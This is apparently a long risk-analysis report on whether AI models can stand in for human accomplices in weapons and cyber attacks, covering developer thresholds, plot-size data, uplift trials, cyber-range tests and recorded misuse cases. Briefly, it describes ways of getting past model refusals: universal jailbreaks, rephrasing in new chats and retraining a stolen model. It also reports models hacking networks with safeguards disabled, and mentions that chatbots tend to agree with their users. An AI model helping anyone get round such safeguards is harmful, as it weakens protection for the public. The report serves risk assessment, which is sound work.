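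On shorter and better-defined work, Mythos 5.1 already matches the people a team might hire. In one test, a model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, then has to predict the properties of others and design new ones. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the US job market have taken the test, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the best of them. The participants had two or three hours, so the test is little evidence of how the model would do on a project that lasts for years.

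Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold because the model rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreports what the scientific literature says, and misjudges how specific or realistic a plan needs to be. The first two weaknesses are in what a leading specialist adds, and the other two affect whether a team without one could trust the model.

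The conclusion seems right on this evidence, but it depends on very few people. Of the three experts who rated the model's help with chemistry, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a score of 0. The testers also mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects shows the weaknesses more strongly than the released one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the model's ability to do AI research before its release, but the card reports no comparable outside judgement on the weapons threshold.

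The decision had less practical effect than it could have. In February, Anthropic's strictest filters did not cover this danger, partly because extending them could obstruct useful biological research. Anthropic has since responded to the risk of substitution by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, though it has not declared that either model crosses the threshold.

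### AI counted as research staff

Weapons thresholds compare a model with one missing specialist, whereas thresholds for automated AI research compare it with many people, most of whom the developer already employs.

| Developer | What the AI must be equivalent to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | A strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Not stated |
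| Google DeepMind | "any team of researchers" at Google that works on improving AI | About the same as the team |
| Anthropic, first condition | All of its research scientists and research engineers | No more than five times as much |

OpenAI's High level describes AI that adds to a company's research staff, while the other two thresholds describe AI that replaces them. For a company with 500 researchers, High would mean something like 500 extra engineers, each still with a person to direct them. This requires much less judgement from the AI, so a model could reach High well before the other two thresholds. OpenAI's higher level, Critical, covers AI research that needs no human researchers.

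Google's "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI must be able to replace every team, or at least one. A model that could replace eight out of ten such teams would cross the threshold only under the second reading. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by referring to its "entire set" of researchers. In March 2025 it had also set a lower level, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work.

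The cost limits matter because a company can always hire more researchers, so an AI that costs far more than a person would change little. An AI that did a team's work at three times the price would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's. The weapons threshold has no cost limit, and a team that cannot find a willing specialist at any salary might pay a great deal for a substitute.

The standard set by staff also changes over time. As researchers hand over more of their work to AI, their jobs increasingly consist of what the AI cannot do. A company that asks whether AI could replace its present staff may therefore keep answering no, even when the AI does most of what the staff did two years earlier. OpenAI's comparison with 2024 avoids this problem, much as the 2023 baseline does for weapons.

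Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its research staff, especially the more senior ones. Part of the evidence came from CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code and messages from a past date and must diagnose problems that its engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full substitute would score at least 85%. In the August report, according to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally scored 62.8%. METR judged that Mythos 5.1 would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, because its judgement was still below expert level. The testers of its biological abilities had reached much the same conclusion.

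Any replacement test could miss a dramatic speedup in progress if a few people were still indispensable. Anthropic therefore has a second condition, which is that it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power ninefold in a year, the doubled rate would fit two such years into one and multiply it 81-fold. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they reported being about four times as productive on average, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high.

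When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that its measures lag somewhat, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

Thresholds for automated research are relevant to small teams, even though they do not describe an attacker. Anthropic includes weapons development among the fields where automated research would be dangerous, although it currently tests only AI research. A model that could replace a large research staff could presumably fill several gaps in a small team at once. Three people with access to it would still count as a small team, but they would have something like an organization's division of labour.

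## What accomplices add and cost besides knowledge

The skill formula includes only an accomplice's knowledge. An accomplice also carries things, gets into places, spots mistakes and keeps the others motivated, and a model that supplies the same knowledge may do none of this. But someone has to recruit the accomplice, and he could reveal the plan.

### What another person brings

A model can do much of an accomplice's work when that work happens on a computer. People still have to do the physical work, and a lone person can't do a job that needs people in two places at once, no matter how good the model's advice is.

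Access is harder for a model to replace than knowledge. An accomplice may have a key, a license or a job in a building that the others cannot enter, and a model cannot provide any of these.

A colleague also catches errors, partly because he makes different ones. If two people each independently overlook a certain mistake 20% of the time, both overlook it only 4% of the time. Asking the same model twice may help much less, since it can miss the same mistake both times.

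Being in a group may also help people persist. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a study of extremists in the United States, found that people who radicalized within a small clique were 5.5 times as likely as others to go on to violent crime rather than stop at vague threats. Cliques may attract people who were already more determined, so this doesn't show that belonging to one made violence more likely.

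Accomplices want pay or a say in the plan, and they quarrel, which in the earlier example cut a group of ten's chances by more than half. Recruiting them is also risky, because the recruiter has to reveal something about the plan before knowing whether the person will join, and someone who refuses may go to the police.

### Group size in real plots

Studies of terrorist plots mostly find that groups do better than individuals. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers plots in the United States and counts everyone who helped prepare them, including people prosecutors never charged. *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024) reports that Kenyon and colleagues analyzed specialist files on people convicted of extremist offenses in England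 and Wales.

| Sample | One person | Small team | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 US plots, 1980–2015: full or partial success | 50% | 61% (two or three people) | 73% (four or more) |
| 143 people in England and Wales: completed the plan | 30% | 40% (pairs) | 41% |

The British gap could easily be chance, since there were only 44 lone attackers and 20 people who acted in pairs. The American gap is too large to be chance, but it may have other causes. Police who stop a plot early may stop it before the plotter has recruited anyone, which would make failed plots look small. Environmental extremists were also responsible for a quarter of the American plots. Jensen and colleagues found that these extremists mostly commit property crimes, which succeed more often than violent plots, and that attacks on infrastructure often require co-offenders with particular skills.

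START suggests that several people can divide the preparatory work so that no one person's behavior attracts much attention, though it calls this explanation largely conjecture.

Estimates made for insurers suggest the opposite. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2010), the modeling firm Risk Management Solutions estimated that the authorities are twice as likely to intercept a plot involving three people as a plot involving one, and that the chance is up to 95% for ten. A constant risk of about 26% per person would roughly reproduce both figures. The firm's figures come from a model rather than from counts of plots, and they clearly don't fit the American sample, in which most of the larger groups succeeded.

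The two sources probably concern different kinds of plot. The insurers' model covers major attacks, and complicated plots succeed less often. In START's data, the success rate fell from 68% for plots with at most two known preparatory acts to 24% for those with more than ten. Of 121 jihadist plots to use violence in the United States since 1993, only 15 succeeded completely, according to START (2017). Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that Al Qaeda's core and the groups on its periphery used about 13 or 14 people per attack, while sympathizers used just over ten. The larger networks seemed more disciplined but succeeded less often. A weapons project of the kind the frameworks describe would be more like these plots than like arson, so the 73% figure probably makes large groups look more successful than they would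 be.

The analysis by Jensen and colleagues is the most useful here because it separates having accomplices from looking for them. They modeled the outcomes of violent plots using about 1,500 records, each pairing one person with one plot. Acting alone had no statistically clear effect on whether a plot succeeded. Existing ties apparently help, since each additional tie to other extremists was associated with 26% higher odds of success. Attempts to recruit were associated with 82% lower odds, so looking for new accomplices apparently hurts a plot's chances.

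In the same data, group members rarely betrayed a plot. Among foiled mass-casualty plots, the police learned of the plan from someone in the group in about 4% of cases, from members of the community in 33%, and through informants or undercover agents in 25%. The plotters presumably took some of these informants and agents for accomplices. Someone who can use a model instead of recruiting doesn't have to approach anyone, which looks like one of the riskiest steps, but he can still reveal his plans in other ways. Plotters who expressed a threat beforehand had 79% lower odds of success, and Kenyon and colleagues found that lone attackers were more likely than others to signal their intent online.

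### What exposure does to the odds

The team of three in the skill formula succeeds with probability 0.122. If each of the two accomplices independently exposes the plan with probability 0.1, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The team's chance of success then falls to 0.122 × 0.81 = 0.099.

Now suppose an AI replaces both accomplices, supplies only the knowledge they had, and never exposes the plan. One person working with it succeeds with probability 0.122, almost a quarter higher than the human team's chance, even though the AI adds no skill beyond the team's.

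The uplift depends on the baseline. The person with AI gains 2.3 percentage points over the human team. He gains 12 points, a fiftyfold increase, over working alone without AI, when his chance was 0.002. The larger figure is the right one for someone who could never have found two accomplices.

The effect grows with the number of people the AI replaces.

| Team size | Chance of success if nobody talks | With a 0.1 risk per accomplice | Gain if AI replaces everyone but one |
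|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.261 | 0.137 |
| 8 | 0.743 | 0.355 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.336 | 0.531 |

With human accomplices, the best team has eight members, because a ninth adds more risk than skill. If the risk per accomplice were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the best team would have five members.

This assumes that the accomplices have already agreed. Suppose each candidate says yes with probability 0.2, reports the recruiter with probability 0.05, and otherwise declines quietly. The recruiter then gets a yes before a report with probability 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and finds two accomplices without being reported with probability 0.8² = 0.64. That lowers the human team's overall chance to 0.063, about half the lone person's chance with the AI.

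### How often people talk

The best-known attempt to estimate how often people leak is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. If N people share a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, his model gives:

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

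For a small group, the risk of exposure is roughly N × p × t, so doubling the number of people doubles the risk. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. The estimate was about four in a million for both the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which health officials left Black men untreated, and 245 in a million for misleading forensic work at the FBI. Even at the FBI rate, two accomplices would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing a plan within a year, compared with 19% over the whole project in the example above.

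Grimes deliberately chose inputs that made leaks look unlikely. In the FBI case he counted 500 people as sharing the secret, although only 28 agents were involved in the discredited hair analysis. Using 28 instead raises p to about 0.4% a year, which is eighteen times as high but still far below 10%.

His original paper also contained a mathematical error that made some of its curves show the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. The magazine Little Atoms objected that nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

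In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) raises more serious objections. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so his sample may exaggerate how often people talk. It contains just three cases, which have little in common. Grimes also treated whole institutions as conspirators, which lowers the estimate. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the whistleblowers were colleagues who found out, not conspirators. This fits the American evidence that members of a plot seldom report it but people around them often do.

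A weapons team also needs to stay secret only until it acts. Hagen notes that many conspiracies succeed if they stay hidden just long enough.

Probably no single leak rate applies to everyone. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who argues that a conspiracy is likely to come out when defectors risk little and stand to gain a lot. An accomplice who could go to prison for what he has already done has a strong reason to keep quiet, while a hired technician who has just worked out what the job is for has much less to lose. The 0.1 in the example might therefore be too high for two brothers and too low for two strangers.

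Groups can reduce the risk by limiting who knows whom, but this makes it harder to coordinate members, a dilemma that *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* describes as constant. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) covers models that score a network by multiplying a measure of secrecy by a measure of information flow. In these models, the best network has everyone talking to everyone when detection is unlikely, but it can be better for all contact to run through one person when outsiders may intercept messages.

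Ten people have 45 links in the first arrangement and nine in the second. But people who never speak to each other cannot catch each other's mistakes, so the group loses some of the benefit of having accomplices. Someone who works with a model instead of accomplices has no links to other people, except possibly one to the company that runs the model.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of followers, its own laboratories and businesses, and probably hundreds of millions of dollars. Few private groups have had more labour, money or space. Its chemical attacks killed about twenty people, but there is no good evidence that its biological program killed anyone. The leaders limited the talent they could use by keeping the weapons work within an inner circle and valuing loyalty highly.

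The movement's size also made it conspicuous. Followers' families complained about it for years, and it murdered some members who wanted to leave and a lawyer who represented the families. By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid its premises, and the leaders apparently ordered the subway attack to disrupt the raid. The authorities had many warning signs but acted on them too late.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, acted alone in sending them. He died by suicide in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI is right, Ivins had no accomplice who could betray him, and investigators took almost seven years to identify him.

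Ivins did not need an accomplice for access either, because his job gave him training, equipment and a place to work. A model might give a science graduate some of Ivins's knowledge, but not his workplace. His case is therefore better evidence about insiders than about lone individuals in general. Two cases are also too few to tell whether large groups or lone experts are more likely to succeed.

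### Other people's consent as a safeguard

Needing accomplices is a protection if they can refuse to help or report the plan, and AI that makes them unnecessary weakens that protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument about seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do their jobs would not need their cooperation.

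The argument is weaker for a small team than for a coup. Someone who needs two accomplices can choose friends who share his views, and if one refuses he can often ask another. A coup leader who needs thousands of soldiers cannot choose so carefully. The protection is probably strongest for weapons projects that depend on a rare specialist.

One objection is that AI services can also refuse requests and report users, perhaps more reliably than people can, since a company can monitor all its users while an accomplice sees only one plan. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend that developers make their models refuse to help with coups.

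In the earlier example, suppose such a service stops the plan with probability d, either by refusing to help or by alerting someone who intervenes. The lone user then succeeds with probability 0.122 × (1 − d), which is lower than the human team's 0.099 once d exceeds 0.19. A service that stopped the plan one time in five would therefore leave him slightly less likely to succeed than he would be with two human accomplices. But if he could never have recruited anyone, the service would have to stop the plan 98% of the time to leave him no more likely to succeed than he was without AI.

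Refusals by a model also differ from refusals by people, who each decide separately whether to help and remember what was proposed. Copies of a model are likely to respond in much the same way, so a universal jailbreak that works on one will probably work on all of them. A user whose request fails can often rephrase it in a new conversation, and the model may not connect the two attempts. If the company closes his account without telling the police, he loses the model's help but remains free to look for help elsewhere. If he has a stolen copy of the model, he may be able to train it not to refuse.

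## Trials with people working alone and in teams

No published uplift trial on weapons-relevant tasks appears to have compared people working alone with people in teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 studies with human participants, including its own, and none of the designs it lists compares individuals with teams. Anthropic's crop disease exercise, which it used to judge its second weapons threshold, varied who was in each pair but not the number of people. The best comparison of people working alone and in teams comes from an experiment at a consumer goods company.

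Readers can also easily mistake whether a trial tested individuals, teams or organizations. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describe 527 "red teams" (people who play the attacker in a security exercise), each made up of one person. RAND's 2024 study used teams of three, most of which played the role of organizations.

### The planning studies of 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, put researchers into cells of three and asked each cell to write a plan for a biological attack. Three of the 12 main cells worked on each of the four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts then scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale.

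Plans from cells with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from cells without one scored 3.52. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory. But the study compared only eight cells with a model to four without, and the published figures imply a 95% interval for the model's effect from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study therefore didn't rule out a moderate benefit to teams of three, even from the models of 2023.

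RAND's three additional cells show how much the choice of members matters. Two of them worked on the same scenario with the same model. One had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and it scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15 cells. The other knew language models very well but had no biological or operational background, and it scored 5.24, the highest. Mouton and colleagues credit careful reading of the scientific literature, not the model, for the high score. Fewer experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the final discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even allowing for that, the gap between these two teams, which had the same size and tools, was several times the gap between the average scores of cells with and without a model.

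The scenarios featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction and a private military company. Such a group might realistically have three people write its plan, but their score is weak evidence of whether the whole group could carry it out.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each worked alone on five research tasks for about three hours. Half of the participants could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The experts who used GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the trial can't show whether they gained more because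 of their expertise.

OpenAI listed "individuals rather than groups" among the trial's limitations. It defended the choice by saying that individuals have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, and it said it planned to investigate group work later. It also suggested that testing individuals might partly explain why its results looked different from RAND's.

Meta used pairs when it tested its Llama 3 model in 2024, so the early studies covered teams of one, two and three. Comparing their results would not show how uplift changes with team size, because the studies also differed in their models, tasks, deadlines and scoring.

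### Novices in a laboratory

A weapons project requires laboratory work as well as planning, and the largest trial of laboratory work also tested people alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

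The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants had no human help, and let them read online forums but not post in them. Most lone actors are less isolated, since they can still ask strangers innocent-sounding questions. The baseline may therefore be too low for a lone person with ordinary contacts, which would make a model look more useful than it is. However, the trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which few lone novices could obtain.

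The trial mainly tested whether participants could complete three core tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

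The results for separate tasks are more informative. In growing cells, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. These models probably gave these participants a modest benefit, and a very large one seems unlikely.

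The models' mistakes held people back. In one task, the models often gave wrong answers about which specific materials to choose. The AI group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight, while people without AI increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

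Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. A partner with some training could do both. If so, a trial of novices working alone would understate what the same model adds to a team that includes such a partner, even though that team would also have needed less help to begin with.

Gupta and colleagues list two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. Both were too small to show whether AI helped.

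### Novices at a computer

AI has produced much larger gains in tasks that people can complete on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one long coding or problem-solving task, either with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants could check one model's answers against another's.

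Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. But the experts had no AI, could not consult colleagues and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so outperforming them was probably easier than outperforming a team that includes an expert.

In many cases, the models scored higher alone than the novices who used them. Those novices would have done better by copying the model's answer, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that people weren't getting the best out of the models. A second novice might not fix that, since two people who can't judge an answer may talk each other out of a correct one.

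The trial by Gupta and colleagues covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon and simulates a real threat actor more closely. Participants had taken little or no relevant coursework. Each played a lone man with $7,500 in most scenarios and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one. Some wrote a plan with an unreleased model, some wrote one with only the internet, and some wrote one without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

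Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Two features of the design make these results hard to apply to teams. Specialists in terrorism and crime estimated how likely the authorities were to stop each plan if it were carried out by a man with no accomplices who might talk. They would have had to score a four-person plan differently. Gupta and colleagues also excluded anyone with real expertise, on the assumption that experts could manage without the model. That makes sense for a threshold about novices, but it leaves out every team with one trained member, and RAND's cells suggest that such differences can matter more than access to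 AI.

### From one person to a team of three

Results for individuals put some limits on what teams could do. Suppose a team succeeds whenever at least one of its members would have succeeded alone. In the cell-growing task, 55% of individuals succeeded without AI and 69% with it. If three such people tried independently, at least one would succeed 91% of the time without AI and 97% of the time with it. AI raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points for one person but only six for three, because most trios already include someone who can do the task without it.

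More than half of the participants could grow cells, but only about one in 16 completed all three core tasks. As in the skill formula, one team member can succeed at a task where another fails, so a team of three should do considerably better on the whole sequence than three people who each attempt every task alone. The size of that advantage depends on whether the same few people succeed at every task, and on whether novices help or distract each other. Only a trial with teams can show how novices affect each other.

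Such a trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of individuals succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 individuals with AI and 320 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It would also need about 115 teams of three with AI and 115 without, assuming a team succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. The total would be roughly 1,300 people, compared with 153 in the actual trial. Showing that uplift differs between individuals and teams could require even more people. Developers could save money by using easier tasks with higher success rates, but the results would be weaker evidence about hard projects.

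### The Cybernetic Teammate

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports on the experiment that did vary team size, which involved 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real problems from their own business units between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who met by video call. Participants had one day to come up with five ideas, choose one and develop it into a proposal. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

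The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people who worked alone without AI. The intervals are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

| Condition | Number | Quality | 95% interval | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 people | 0 | Baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 pairs | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 people | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 7.7% |
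| Pair, with AI | 126 pairs | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. The difference was 0.13 in the lone person's favor, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.35, so one person with AI was at worst slightly behind a pair. This is good evidence that AI can make up for a missing colleague in terms of average quality.

AI raised quality by 0.37 for individuals but by only 0.15 for pairs, and the gain for pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.24). One would expect this pattern if a partner and an AI supply some of the same things. However, the difference between the two gains is uncertain, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.55, so the experiment doesn't establish that individuals gain more than pairs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the individual gain came from AI doing what a teammate would have done, and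 40% from help that pairs also received. They call this split indicative, and it may be very inaccurate because it depends on the uncertain estimate of 0.15 for pairs.

#### What the AI replaced

Much of the benefit seems to have come from knowledge outside people's own field. Without AI, research staff who worked alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared. Among employees who did not regularly develop new products, AI improved individual work by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 (standard error 0.23) for a human partner. Individuals with AI also reported a larger increase in enthusiasm and energy than pairs without it, though mood after one day is weak evidence about who would persist for a year.

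A human partner still seemed to help people judge ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers several possible reasons, including that chatbots tend to agree with their users, while colleagues object. AI users still ended up with better ideas because they had better ones to choose from.

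Pairs with AI were also about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, though this result is borderline (p = 0.06). Even where a second person hardly changes average quality, they may still be valuable for projects that only work if the result is exceptional, which presumably include developing a new kind of weapon.

#### Why product ideas are a weak proxy

A product proposal only has to persuade a reader, and nobody in the experiment had to make the product. A dull paragraph might lower the proposal's score by a fraction of a point, whereas one missed step in a laboratory can ruin weeks of work. GPT-4 was well suited to writing proposals, and many people kept more than three quarters of its text. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, newer models also wrote fluent instructions, but someone still had to carry them out by hand.

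The participants were also experienced, with an average of about 11 years at the company, so they could recognize a bad suggestion about a product such as diapers. They lacked another department's ordinary expertise, which a model can supply more easily than the rare expertise in Anthropic's second threshold. None of them had to hide what they were doing. The pairs were mostly strangers and had one day together, too little time to develop the habits of an established team.

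Some of these differences may make AI look less useful than it would be in a weapons project. The participants had little experience with AI, and the model dates from 2024, so a skilled user with a current model might gain more. The experiment shows that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to a written plan, but the laboratory trial is a better guide to how much AI helps people carry out a plan.

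### Tests with no team

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model without human participants, because the model can do the work itself. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. An earlier range simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

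AISI published a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into a hardened company network in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

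One person with up to $1,000, RAND's weakest category, could afford such an attack. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. A lone beginner would have to get past the safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid detection. A skilled team could do more of this itself. The test therefore shows that the middle part of the attack needs no team, but the same model might still be more useful to a criminal gang than to a beginner.

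The model's abilities are also still limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at easy challenges, 30% at medium ones and 39% at hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Human experts might therefore still add something at that level, but a test without people can't show how much.

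OpenAI's decision about the Critical threshold in cybersecurity also concerned the model alone. In its August 2026 statement on Astra, OpenAI cited expert assessments and several days of internal coding and cybersecurity tests. It did not compare people with and without the model, which the threshold did not require. AISI later said that its range result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

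Evaluators in biology can't leave people out in this way as long as laboratory work needs them, so they still have to decide how many people should work together in a trial.

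## Recorded misuse by single operators and small groups

In real cases of misuse, unlike in trials, people choose their own goals, accomplices and AI tools. Investigators can often count the victims, but they have to infer how many people took part, usually from accounts, messages and files. Any claim about what those people could have done without AI is a further guess.

### The September 2026 cases

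Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers state-linked, criminal and politically motivated actors. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models, except for one company that tried to copy a model's abilities.

The clearest example of how much one person can do is a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and suppliers in spring 2026 and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The hacktivist also used tens of millions of leaked and stolen records to build a search site that exposed people linked to a political movement.

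Other cases illustrate the speed, scale and depth by which Anthropic judges uplift. One criminal linked to the ShinyHunters collective went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. A Chinese-speaking espionage group found more than a dozen possible previously unknown software flaws in a month. These figures don't measure how much of this the attackers, who all used AI, could have done without it.

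Headlines often make the number of people involved seem clearer than it is. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes the espionage group's search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, but it describes a team with several parallel lines of work and about fifty target organizations, and doesn't give the team's size.

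The ShinyHunters affiliates are also hard to classify, because they seemed to work separately with their own tools, yet Anthropic concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation. Whether an affiliate counts as an individual or as part of an organization depends on what the collective gives them, which outsiders can seldom see.

Some people who appear to work alone have a state behind them. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Anthropic believes a single operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, writing files on religious leaders. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs office went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office, which may be many more people than one operator. In either case, an organization apparently needed fewer staff, which isn't the same as a small team gaining an organization's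 abilities.

A consultant in Mali, probably working alone, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a state intelligence service surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Claude could do the work of engineers he would otherwise have had to hire, but he still needed access to the country's phone networks, which only the state could give him.

### Earlier cases compared

Investigators had made similar claims about team size before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion campaign by one criminal. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) concerns a group that the company believes was backed by the Chinese state. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (early 2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports break-ins to firewalls, which guard company networks.

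| Case | What investigators observed | Number of people they inferred | What they thought it would have taken without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organizations potentially affected in a month; demands of $75,000 to $500,000 or more | One | "an entire cybercriminal team" |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions | Several operators, number not stated | About ten people |
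| Firewalls, 2026 | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries; at least two commercial AI services | One person or a small group | A much larger and more skilled team |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | One | A team of operators |

#### The extortion campaign

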